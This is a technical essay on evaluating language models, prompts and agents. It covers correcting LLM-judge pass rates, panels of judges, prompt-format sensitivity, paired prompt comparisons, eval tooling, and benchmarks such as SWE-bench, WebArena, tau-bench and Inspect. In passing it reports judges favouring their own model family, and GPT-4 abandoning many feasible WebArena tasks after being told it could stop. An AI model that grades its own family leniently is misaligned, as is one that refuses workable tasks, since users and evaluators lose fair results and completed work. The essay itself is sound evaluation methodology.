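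### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Kappa does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. For that the evaluator needs two numbers from the human-graded sample: sensitivity, the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of bad replies that it fails. The pass rate that a judge reports mixes correct passes with mistaken ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

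Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 60 percent of 1,000 replies, the corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.65, or about 46 percent. As a check, the judge would pass about 439 of 462 good replies and 161 of 538 bad ones, for a total of 600.

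With these values, the judge's figure is too high when the true rate is below about 86 percent and too low when it is above that. The judge also shrinks differences, so if a new prompt raises the true rate by 10 points, the judge's figure rises by only 6.5.

The correction adds uncertainty, since sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Let *p* be the observed rate on *n* replies, *θ* the corrected rate, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ the sensitivity and specificity, estimated from *m*₁ good and *m*₀ bad replies. Then the standard error is approximately

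√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ ) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1).

If people graded 100 good and 100 bad replies, the corrected estimate in the example has a standard error of 4.7 points and a 95 percent interval of about 37 to 55 percent. Without the correction, the standard error would be 1.5 points, but the estimate itself would be wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, which means that the judge barely distinguishes good replies from bad. The denominator is then close to zero, so small errors in either rate change the result a lot.

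The judge may not be worth using at all. If the team ignored it and had people grade 200 randomly chosen replies, the standard error would be 3.5 points, which is smaller than with the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be for its corrected grades to give a smaller error than the same number of human labels alone. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even if the judge can grade unlimited replies. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

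A weaker judge can still be worth using if the team reuses the human labels over many later evaluations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It estimated a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 from 164 human-labelled pairs, then applied the correction to results from 65,704 pairs. This works only if the error rates stay the same. They can stay the same even if the share of good replies changes, but a judge that is more lenient towards models from its own family has a different specificity for each model it grades. A team that switches its chatbot to a new model should therefore have people grade a fresh sample.

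### Panels of judges

Another popular remedy is to have several judges vote. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed a panel of smaller models from different families instead of one large judge. The hope was that different models would make different mistakes, so the majority would outvote any model that made one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven developers. Three of the four datasets ask about the logical relation between short texts and have labels from 100 people per item. RewardBench, the other one, asks which of two replies is better. Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated and converted this into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges with an average correlation *φ* between their errors, the formula is

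*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Effective votes from nine judges | Majority vote correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
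| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items but were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If their errors had been independent, they would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. Choosing judges from different developers did not help much, since the most strongly correlated pair was a Claude and a Gemini model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) similarly found that a Gemma and a Qwen judge shared more errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes.

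Other tests also found little gain from combining judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of several judges' scores was not clearly better than the best judge on any of seven sets of graded data. Most of these tests use fixed labels, and judges may make less correlated errors when grading long, open answers.

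Still, a team needs human labels to know which judge is best. Without them, a panel at least protects against relying on one bad judge. It also weakens the effect of each judge's preference for its own answers, although Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among judges from five model families did not remove it. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor of each judge's reliability and used it to choose the judges for each text. On summaries and on answers drawn from retrieved documents, this matched human scores better than single judges or fixed panels did. However, the predictor learns from human scores, so a team still has to collect them.

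### What to record about a judge

A judge's score depends on the judge's version and prompt as well as on the replies. Even with the version fixed, verdicts can change between runs. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness, and between 0.13 and 9.7 percent of verdicts changed from run to run, depending on the judge. Different judges disagreed much more. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude Sonnet judges ranked 18 to 29 percent of model pairs in opposite orders, although cut-off answers may have affected this figure. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and results from more than one judge.

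*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, September 2026) presents a documentation template for judges, with 45 questions on five cards. The questions cover the judge's model family, version, settings and date of access, every part of the prompt, and how verdicts become a final score. Evaluators also report which other models and prompts they tried, and whether they changed the criteria along the way, which is common because people's criteria shift as they grade. Without the number of attempts, a reader cannot tell whether a judge agrees well with people or scored best by chance among, say, 30 prompts tried on a small sample.

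JudgeArena, which Lushtaku and colleagues released in August 2026, records much of the technical part automatically. It runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench with any judge the user chooses. For each run, it saves the command, the full configuration, the software versions and a table of every verdict. The configuration includes the judge's prompt, whether the software swapped the order of the answers, and the length at which it cut them off.

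The record should also include the scoring rule. By default, JudgeArena has the judge score both answers from 0 to 10 and converts the difference *d* into a win probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.3*d*)). An answer that scores 8 against 5 therefore gets 0.71 of a win, whereas a plain verdict would give it a full win. For this reason, JudgeArena's results are not comparable with the benchmarks' published leaderboards.

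Many benchmarks used GPT-4o as their judge, and OpenAI is retiring it, so soon nobody will be able to repeat those evaluations exactly. A team that has to replace its judge can run the new one on replies that humans have already graded and estimate its sensitivity and specificity. The team can then compare pass rates from before and after the change, corrected for each judge's errors.

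## Testing prompts and the applications built on them (from 2023)

Before 2023, researchers testing language models rarely reported their prompts' layout because they assumed it mattered much less than the choice of model. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They changed only the formatting: capitalization, spacing, option numbering, and the mark between a label such as "Passage" and the text after it. For each task, they drew ten formats at random and measured the spread (the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst). The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and spreads reached 76 points with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B.

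Formatting also changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other had a 14 percent chance of leading by at least two points under another. In 76 percent of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so small samples do not explain them.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, did the same for wording. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the instructions of 25 tasks, and a person removed the paraphrases that changed the meaning, leaving roughly 200 per task. With 14 more tasks that already had human-written paraphrases, the study covered 39 tasks, 20 models and 6.5 million test instances. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in instructions to write a word without a given letter lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. On one reasoning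 task, the model T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another.

### Rigid grading and newer models

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that the graders caused much of this spread. Different prompts lead a model to phrase its answers differently, and rigid graders penalise that. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each. Where they could, they graded the answers twice, once by the usual method (option probabilities or extraction code) and once with a judge given the correct answer.

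With probability scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on the ARC-Challenge science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent with the judge, as the average correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Sufficiently flexible code could do as well as a judge. On the maths benchmark MATH, where the code recognises equivalent expressions, scores were about as stable with code as with the judge.

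Two of their other results show that some sensitivity remains. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the rankings of the same four models had an average correlation of only 0.50 even with the judge. People also graded a sample of the answers, and for 27 percent of the questions the answer was right under some prompts and wrong under others. These changes largely cancel out, so average accuracy can hold steady while two customers who ask the same thing in different words get different answers.

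*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports the most extreme recent spread, 91.6 points, for a 7-billion-parameter model on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. The model's accuracy under the worst prompt was therefore at most 8.4 percent, while guessing would give about 50. Rigid grading probably explains this result too, since the model was most likely writing answers that the grader could not parse. A smaller model in the same study had a spread of 2.8 points, so size is a poor guide to robustness among models of this class.

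Some changes to a question reduce frontier models' accuracy more than others. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in points, under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Paraphrases | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt |
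|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 5.7 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.6 |

These losses are somewhat overstated, because Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once and the worst of several single runs is partly bad luck. GPT-5 might also have done better with more reasoning. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three very different prompts, and GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 percent. A score that close to 100 percent has little room to vary, but the scores of two small reasoning models, which were around 60 percent, also varied by less than two points.

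Scores for open-ended writing are less stable across prompt wordings. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how far models depart from the familiar when they invent a creature from another planet. Across six wordings of the request, the mean score of Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and that of GPT-6 Astra from 2.13 to 5.07. Claude scored higher under four wordings and GPT-6 Astra under two. With ten responses per wording, some of this variation is chance.

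The choice of prompt matters more for a ranking when the models' scores are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran 15 models with a generic, a standard and a more specific prompt. Changing the prompt moved a typical model's overall score by only 14 percent of the gap between the best and worst models, and the strong models stayed clearly ahead of the weak ones. But some models moved by up to seven places, because many of the scores were close together.

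### Averaging over prompts or choosing one

Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that the right way to summarize a model's scores across prompts depends on who will use the result. A laboratory presenting a new model should report the average over many prompts, since users will phrase their requests in many ways. A company that will use the model with one fixed prompt cares about the score on the best prompt it can find. These two scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place with 74 percent on their best prompts, but averaged only 17 and 15 percent across prompts.

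Averaging scores over several prompts reduces an error that remains however many tasks are added. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 4 points. A score from one prompt then typically differs from the average across prompts by about 4 points, even with a million tasks. Averaging over *m* randomly chosen prompts reduces this error to 4/√*m*, or about 1.3 points for ten prompts. Using ten prompts doesn't have to require ten times as many model calls. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested OpenAI's models, they drew a random paraphrase for each task, so one pass through the dataset covered many wordings.

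A third summary counts a task as passed only if the model is right under every wording. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eight open models. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4 percent of the school maths problems in GSM8K as originally worded, but only 38.2 percent under every rewording. This is a severe standard. The study used about 20 rewordings per problem on average, and a model with an independent 95 percent chance on each of 20 rewordings would get all of them right only 36 percent of the time. A language model checked that the rewordings kept the correct answer, and the researchers did not compare its judgments with people's. The strict count suits an application in which one wrong answer does serious harm, but it depends so much on the number of rewordings that it means little without that number.

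Someone evaluating a prompt keeps the model version fixed, so the result may not carry over to another model. Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt format's effect on one model only weakly predicted its effect on another.

The provider will eventually retire the fixed version, however. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and it will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. A team that keeps its rejected prompts and its dataset can repeat the comparison on the replacement model.

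### Comparing two prompts on the same tasks

Suppose the shop runs both of its prompts on the same 200 messages. Prompt A passes on 160 (80 percent) and prompt B, with its extra sentence about admitting gaps in the policy, passes on 146 (73 percent). The passes overlap like this:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 136 | 24 |
| A fails | 10 | 30 |

On 166 messages the prompts have the same result. The whole difference comes from the other 34, and it is (24 − 10)/200, or 7 points. To find its standard error, give each message a 1 if only A passes, a −1 if only B passes and a 0 otherwise. The difference in pass rates is the average of these numbers. If *b* messages pass only under A and *c* only under B, the standard error of the average is

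√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*.

The standard error here is √(34 − 0.98)/200, or about 2.9 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for A's lead runs from 1.4 to 12.6 points, so chance would not easily explain the lead.

If the shop had kept only the two pass rates, it might have treated them as independent samples. The standard error would then be

√( 0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.73 × 0.27/200 ),

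or about 4.2 points. The interval would run from −1.3 to 15.3, and the lead would no longer stand out. This calculation overstates the uncertainty because both prompts tend to fail on the same hard messages. An unusually hard sample lowers both pass rates together and has less effect on the difference. With separate messages for each prompt, the shop would need about 430 per prompt to match the precision it gets from 200 shared ones.

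McNemar's test, which Sclar and colleagues used to check their reversals, treats each of the 34 messages as a coin toss, equally likely to favour either prompt if the two are equally good. In that case, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur about 2.4 percent of the time. Both methods need every message's grade under each prompt, so the evaluation harness has to save individual grades as well as totals.

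The 34 messages are also the ones to read. Perhaps most of the 24 that only A passes are about refunds the policy covers, and B's extra sentence led the model to tell customers it doesn't. The 10 that only B passes may involve real gaps in the policy, where the model invented a rule under prompt A. In that case the shop should reword the extra sentence and test again, because dropping it would bring back the invented rules.

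### Datasets built from failures

No public benchmark contains the shop's policy or its customers' messages, so the shop has to build its own dataset. Anthropic recommends starting with the checks that developers already make by hand, then turning bug reports and support requests into tasks, prioritising the failures that affect users most. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), written at Google about coding agents, gives similar advice. It recommends picking one recent mistake, such as forgetting to run the tests before declaring the work finished, and writing a test for that behaviour alone. When such a test fails, the developer knows what went wrong, which a two-point drop on a large benchmark does not show.

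The pass rate on a dataset made only of failures will be much lower than on ordinary messages. Such a dataset also biases comparisons against the current prompt. If the shop collects messages that failed under prompt A, then A starts near zero and almost any new prompt will look like an improvement. Some of those failures also happened by chance, and would pass if the shop ran prompt A again. Adding a random sample of ordinary messages gives the team a fairer comparison and a realistic pass rate.

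The dataset also needs cases in which a behaviour should not occur, as does the refund test for agents. When Anthropic developed web search for its Claude chatbot, it wrote some tasks in which the model should search, such as finding out the weather, and others in which it should answer from memory, such as naming the founder of Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the evaluation. The dataset for the shop's prompt B likewise needs both questions that the policy covers and questions that it does not.

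Each time a developer reads the failures and edits the prompt, the prompt fits those tasks a little better, whether or not it improves on others. Choosing the highest-scoring of many prompts has a similar effect. Suppose ten prompts all have a true pass rate of 80 percent, and their results overlap about as much as those of A and B. On 200 tasks, the best of them will score about 83 percent on average, and the extra 3 points are luck. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the chosen prompt on tasks that played no part in the choice. These held-out tasks become less useful as a check if the team keeps using them to decide on further edits.

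Automatic prompt writing makes this more pressing. Mullen and Gunderman describe a loop in which a language model rewrites its own system prompt until a failing test passes, while the other tests check that nothing else breaks. The loop can try far more versions than a person would. If it also uses the other tests to accept or reject versions, they are no longer held out either.

### Capability suites and regression suites

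Anthropic separates tasks by what a team wants to learn from them. A capability suite holds tasks that the system mostly fails, and the team works to raise the pass rate. A regression suite holds tasks that the system already handles, so its pass rate should stay near 100 percent, and a drop suggests that a change has broken something. Once the system passes a capability task reliably, the team can move it to the regression suite. For the shop, a customer message about two orders at once might start in the capability suite and later move to the regression suite.

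The regression suite matters because prompt changes often have side effects. A sentence that fixes one kind of reply can make another kind worse, as happened with prompt B, and a developer who checks only the replies she meant to fix will not notice. Mullen and Gunderman regard catching such side effects as the main purpose of an evaluation suite, ahead of measuring improvements.

A single failure on a regression suite is weak evidence, though. If a system has a 99 percent chance of passing each of 100 tasks, it will pass all of them in only 37 percent of runs. A team that rejected every change after one failed task would mostly be rejecting harmless changes. Mullen and Gunderman instead run the tests in batches and follow the pass rates over time. For a task that matters a great deal, such as never revealing another customer's address, the team can rerun the task many times and read every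 failure. (How much an agent's results vary between runs is a subject of its own.)

### EvalGen and criteria that change

Teams often find out what they want from a prompt only when they see its output. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of their tool EvalGen. The tool suggests criteria for a prompt's outputs and writes several candidate graders for each, some as code and some as instructions for a judge model. The user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the graders that best match these marks.

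This procedure assumes that the user's standards stay the same throughout, but when nine practitioners tried the tool, their standards changed. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria after seeing how the model behaved. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also work out those criteria by grading. Nine people is a small sample, but the problem is easy to imagine at the shop. A member of staff who grades for accuracy and politeness may need to add a criterion at the fortieth reply, when she first sees a polite, accurate one that promises a phone call the shop never makes.

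She graded the first 39 replies with an older rubric than the rest. If she graded prompt A's replies before prompt B's, she also graded B's more strictly, which may explain part of A's lead. She can avoid this by settling the rubric on a small trial batch, then grading the replies from both prompts in mixed order without knowing which prompt produced which. If she changes the rubric later, she has to regrade the earlier replies.

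Any judge that applies the finished rubric needs to be checked against human judgments. A team can also test whether a grader's scores fall when a text is deliberately made worse. Dejl and Pearson (2026) used *EvalSense*, a tool from NHS England, to evaluate clinical notes written by six models, and found that different graders ranked different models first. They then had a model rewrite notes with increasingly serious changes of meaning. One judge's scores had a correlation of 0.999 with the severity of the changes, compared with 0.049 for the word-matching metric ROUGE-2. This test needs no human labels, but it would not reveal a judge's bias toward models from its own family.

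### OpenAI Evals and Promptfoo

Developers can keep such tests in ordinary software. OpenAI Evals and Promptfoo, two widely known tools, divide a test into the same parts. (OpenAI Evals here means the hosted product, not the open-source library that OpenAI released under the same name in 2023.)

| Part | OpenAI Evals | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|
| Task | a row in an uploaded data file | a test case in a configuration file |
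| Prompt | a template in the settings of a run | an entry in the configuration file |
| Model | a name in the settings of a run | a "provider" in the configuration file |
| Grader | a "testing criterion" | an "assertion" |
| Where it runs | on OpenAI's platform | on the developer's computer or an automated build server |

In its guide to the hosted product, OpenAI uses the example of a prompt that sorts IT support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" and "Other". The developer first describes the form of the data. Each row has the text of a ticket, such as a complaint about a monitor that won't turn on, and the correct label, in this case "Hardware". The developer then chooses a grader that checks whether the model's output is identical to the label. For each run, the developer names a model and supplies a prompt template with a gap for the ticket. The software fills the gap from each row,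 collects the outputs and counts the passes and failures. Because the data and grader are separate from the run, the developer can test a second prompt by changing only the template.

In Promptfoo, the developer lists the prompts, the model, the test cases and the assertions in one text file and starts the evaluation with a command. The shop's file would list prompts A and B, one model version and the 200 messages, each with its own assertions. The file can be stored with the application's code, so the build server can run the tests whenever someone edits a prompt, and the team can look up which version of the tests produced a given result. Promptfoo stores replies and reuses them unless the developer turns this off, so a second run with the same prompt can look stable only because Promptfoo did not call the model again.

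On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it is closing its own product. Existing evaluations will become read-only on October 31, and the service will shut down on November 30. OpenAI (2026) recommends moving to Promptfoo, whose developer it agreed to buy in March 2026. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep the software open source and said that 130,000 developers use it each month.

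The migration guide tells developers to rebuild each evaluation by hand and warns that graders based on text similarity may give different scores in the new tool. It also tells them to validate any rebuilt judge before relying on it to detect regressions. A team that saved its old outputs can run the new graders on them. Any difference in the grades then comes from the graders, because the outputs are the same.

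## Environments, end-state checks and repeated trials for agents (2023 and 2024)

Model and prompt evaluations both involve sending text to a model and grading the text it returns. In 2023 researchers were also testing models that clicked through websites and edited software. The result of such work is often something other than text, such as a refund in the database in the shop's refund test.

Many early tests of agents compared the agent's actions, such as clicks, with a reference list of actions. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) objected that this ignores whether the actions worked and penalises other ways of doing the same task. For example, a shop's agent could find an order by the customer's email address or by her name and postcode, and issue the same refund either way. Some tests also ran on saved web pages, so the agent could visit only those pages.

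Three benchmarks, SWE-bench, WebArena and τ-bench ("tau-bench"), let the model or agent approach a task in any way, and a program then checks the resulting code, website or database.

### What an agent evaluation adds

An agent needs tools, and the evaluator has to decide what they allow. An evaluation can test whether an agent follows a rule only if the tools let it break that rule. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop and an airline. Seven of the shop agent's 15 tools change the database, for example by cancelling an order, and the other eight look things up, do sums or hand the customer over to a person. The tools enforce some of the companies' rules, for example by returning an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules on its own, such as the airline's baggage allowance.

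The tools also need something to act on. Zhou and colleagues set up working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and filled them with data from real sites. They avoided live websites because those change without notice and block automated visitors, so two agents tested a week apart might face different tasks. The copies run in Docker containers, which are isolated software packages that run in much the same way on any computer. A script can reset them to the same state before each trial.

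The scaffold connects the model to this environment. In WebArena, it gives the model the task, the current page and the previous action, prompts it for one action, carries that action out and repeats. Because the scaffold is part of the agent, SWE-bench has one leaderboard for complete systems of any design and another, "Bash Only", for comparing language models.

Unlike a model answering a question, an agent can go on indefinitely, so evaluators cap the steps, tokens, time or money that a trial may use. On WebArena, GPT-3.5 tended to repeat invalid actions or exceed the step limit. τ-bench stops a trial after 30 agent actions, counting both tool calls and messages to the customer. An agent that runs out of steps usually hasn't finished the task, so a tight limit tests efficiency as well as ability.

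If the task is a conversation, the agent also needs someone to talk to. τ-bench uses a second language model as the customer, which is faster and less expensive than using people.

### SWE-bench and its two sets of tests

On the website GitHub, programmers report bugs and request features in "issues" and propose code changes in "pull requests". For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. After further checks, 2,294 tasks remained. In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code, on average 438,000 lines, as it stood before the human fix. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and remove.

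There are many ways to fix a bug, so Jimenez and colleagues judged patches by running the project's tests. Comparing a patch with the human fix would have repeated the mistake of comparing clicks. They sorted the tests by running them before and after the human fix. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the fix and passed after it, so they show whether a patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both times, and they show whether a patch breaks something that used to work. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

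To grade a patch, the evaluation harness

1. resets the project to its state before the human fix and installs it;
2. adds the human programmer's tests, which the model has not seen;
3. applies the model's patch, after repairing small formatting errors if necessary;
4. runs the tests and reads each result from the log;
5. passes the attempt if every test on both lists passes, and counts a missing test as a failure.

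Suppose the online shop's software refunds discounted goods at full price. A fail-to-pass test would check that a customer who paid $45 for a $60 blender gets $45 back. A patch that cuts every refund by a quarter would pass this test but fail a pass-to-pass test on goods sold at full price. Under SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule, that patch scores the same as one that changes nothing.

Claude 2, the best model in the first version of the study (2023), resolved 1.96 percent of the issues without an environment to work in. A search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote one patch from them. It could not open other files, and only the grader ran code. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, the search missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.8 percent.

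Most evaluators now use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers reviewed in 2024, and let an agent work in the project's files before it submits a patch. The pass rule is the same. The official grading service runs the two lists of tests in containers, according to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026). On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 97.0 percent on *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from the testing company Vals AI. It ran in a scaffold whose only tool is a command line. DeepSeek V4 Pro came second, solving three fewer tasks, and cost $0.10 per task compared with $1.29 for Claude Opus 5.

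Vals AI has archived SWE-bench Verified as saturated. OpenAI had already stopped reporting it in February, citing faulty tests and contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

### WebArena's checks of answers, pages and databases

WebArena has 812 tasks. Some require the agent to find information and others require it to change a site, so they need different graders. The table gives five examples from Zhou and colleagues.

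| Task | What the grader examines | The attempt passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Name the customer with the most cancellations | the answer | it is exactly "Samantha Jones" |
| Find the name and email address for a phone number | the answer | it contains both |
| Compare the walking and driving times between two places | the answer | a judge finds that both times match the reference |
| Open the merge requests assigned to me | the address of the current page | it is the expected address |
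| Post a question about needing a car in New York | the newest forum post | it is in the New York forum and contains "a car in NYC" |

To check the forum post, the grader looks up the address of the newest post, opens the page and extracts the text. For other tasks, it gets the content by querying the site's database or calling its API.

These checks cover only what their designer thought of. The forum check would pass a nonsensical post as long as it contained the phrase "a car in NYC", and it would miss any damage elsewhere on the site. SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests are meant to catch that kind of damage, and comparing an entire database with a target would also catch it.

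Some WebArena tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop's website does not give, and the agent should report that they can't be done. Zhou and colleagues at first told the models to stop if they believed a task was impossible. With this instruction, GPT-4 recognised 78 percent of the impossible tasks but also gave up on 55 percent of the feasible ones. Without it, GPT-4 recognised 44 percent of the impossible tasks, but its overall success rate rose from 11.7 to 14.4 percent because most tasks are feasible. Five computer science students completed 78 percent of a sample of 170 tasks.

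The 14.4 percent score is now of historical interest, and the benchmark has changed. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) used WebArena-Verified, a version from the software company ServiceNow with audited tasks and reference answers. This version's graders are deterministic, so the same attempt always gets the same verdict. Its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023. *WebChoreArena* (2025) keeps the original websites and types of grader but has longer, more tedious tasks.

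### τ-bench and simulated users

An agent in WebArena or SWE-bench gets its whole assignment at the start. Customers rarely explain everything at once, and they may ask for something the company forbids. τ-bench tests whether an agent can get the information it needs from a customer and follow a written policy while using its tools. Yao and colleagues wrote 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 set at an airline.

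In one task, the simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both amounts, and make the return.

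The grade is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1. The first compares the final database with a target, which in this task differs from the starting database by one return. The second searches the agent's messages for the required information, "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returns the bottle without mentioning the $41.64 scores 0, as does one that states both amounts but makes the exchange. Neither the rest of the conversation nor the number of lookups affects the grade, so an agent that makes the return without asking Davis to confirm it still passes, even though the policy requires confirmation.

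Comparing whole databases works only if each task has exactly one correct final state. If the instructions did not mention a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a credit card in one trial and a gift card in the next, and one of these would not match the target. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps in the instructions by running every shop task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examining the tasks it rarely or never passed.

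GPT-4 simulates the customer. It receives its hidden instructions and the conversation, but not the agent's tool calls. It runs at temperature 1, so the wording of the same request varies between trials, which lets the evaluator check whether the agent handles each version. The simulation costs $0.23 per trial, compared with $0.38 for a GPT-4o agent.

A simulated customer can also make mistakes. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed trials and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. In another, the customer asked for a particular kind of lamp and then accepted the agent's wrong recommendation without checking it. They argue that real customers are careless too and that agents should cope. That is fair in the lamp case, because the agent gave bad advice. But the target database is only right if the customer follows her instructions, so if she departs from them on her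 own, the agent can fail for doing what she asked. *τ-Voice*, a 2026 version with spoken conversations, attributes 79 to 90 percent of failures to the agent, and so up to 21 percent to something else.

Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the agent's prompt to check whether the tasks test rule-following. GPT-4o's pass rate fell by 22.4 points on the airline tasks but only 4.4 points on the shop tasks. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so most of its tasks are a weak test of whether an agent reads the policy. An evaluator can run the same check on any agent that is supposed to follow a document.

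In 2024 the best agent, which used GPT-4o, passed 61.2 percent of trials on the shop tasks and 35.2 percent on the airline tasks. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* now marks 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, so the airline figure in particular is hard to interpret. A second version, τ²-bench, added 114 telecom tasks. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the simulated customer in these tasks also has tools, just as a customer getting technical support may have to change a setting on her own phone.

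*𝜏³-Bench*, from Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, corrects many of the older tasks and reports scores of about 85 percent for text agents that reason before replying. It also adds tasks set in a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. At release, the best model passed about 25 percent of the bank tasks, and only 40 percent when given exactly the documents it needed. In the voice version, simulated callers interrupt the agent and call from noisy places.

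### One framework for models and agents: Inspect

Each of these benchmarks came with its own software, so an evaluator who wanted to run all three had to learn three systems. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released *Inspect*, a general framework for evaluating models and agents. Its current documentation opens with two examples. One is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The other is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, on a computer.

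| Part (Inspect's name) | SimpleQA | Capture the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | questions with reference answers | challenges, each with a flag |
| Solver | one call to the model | an agent that reasons, runs a command, reads the result and repeats |
| Scorer | a judge compares the reply with the reference answer | code looks for the flag in the submitted answer |
| Sandbox | none | a Docker container |
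| Limits | none | three submissions, plus 30 messages in the tutorial's version |

A solver can thus be a bare model call or a complete scaffold, and the rest of the framework handles both in the same way. (Inspect's vocabulary can confuse newcomers. A "task" is the whole evaluation, a "sample" is one test case, and "epochs" are repeated trials.)

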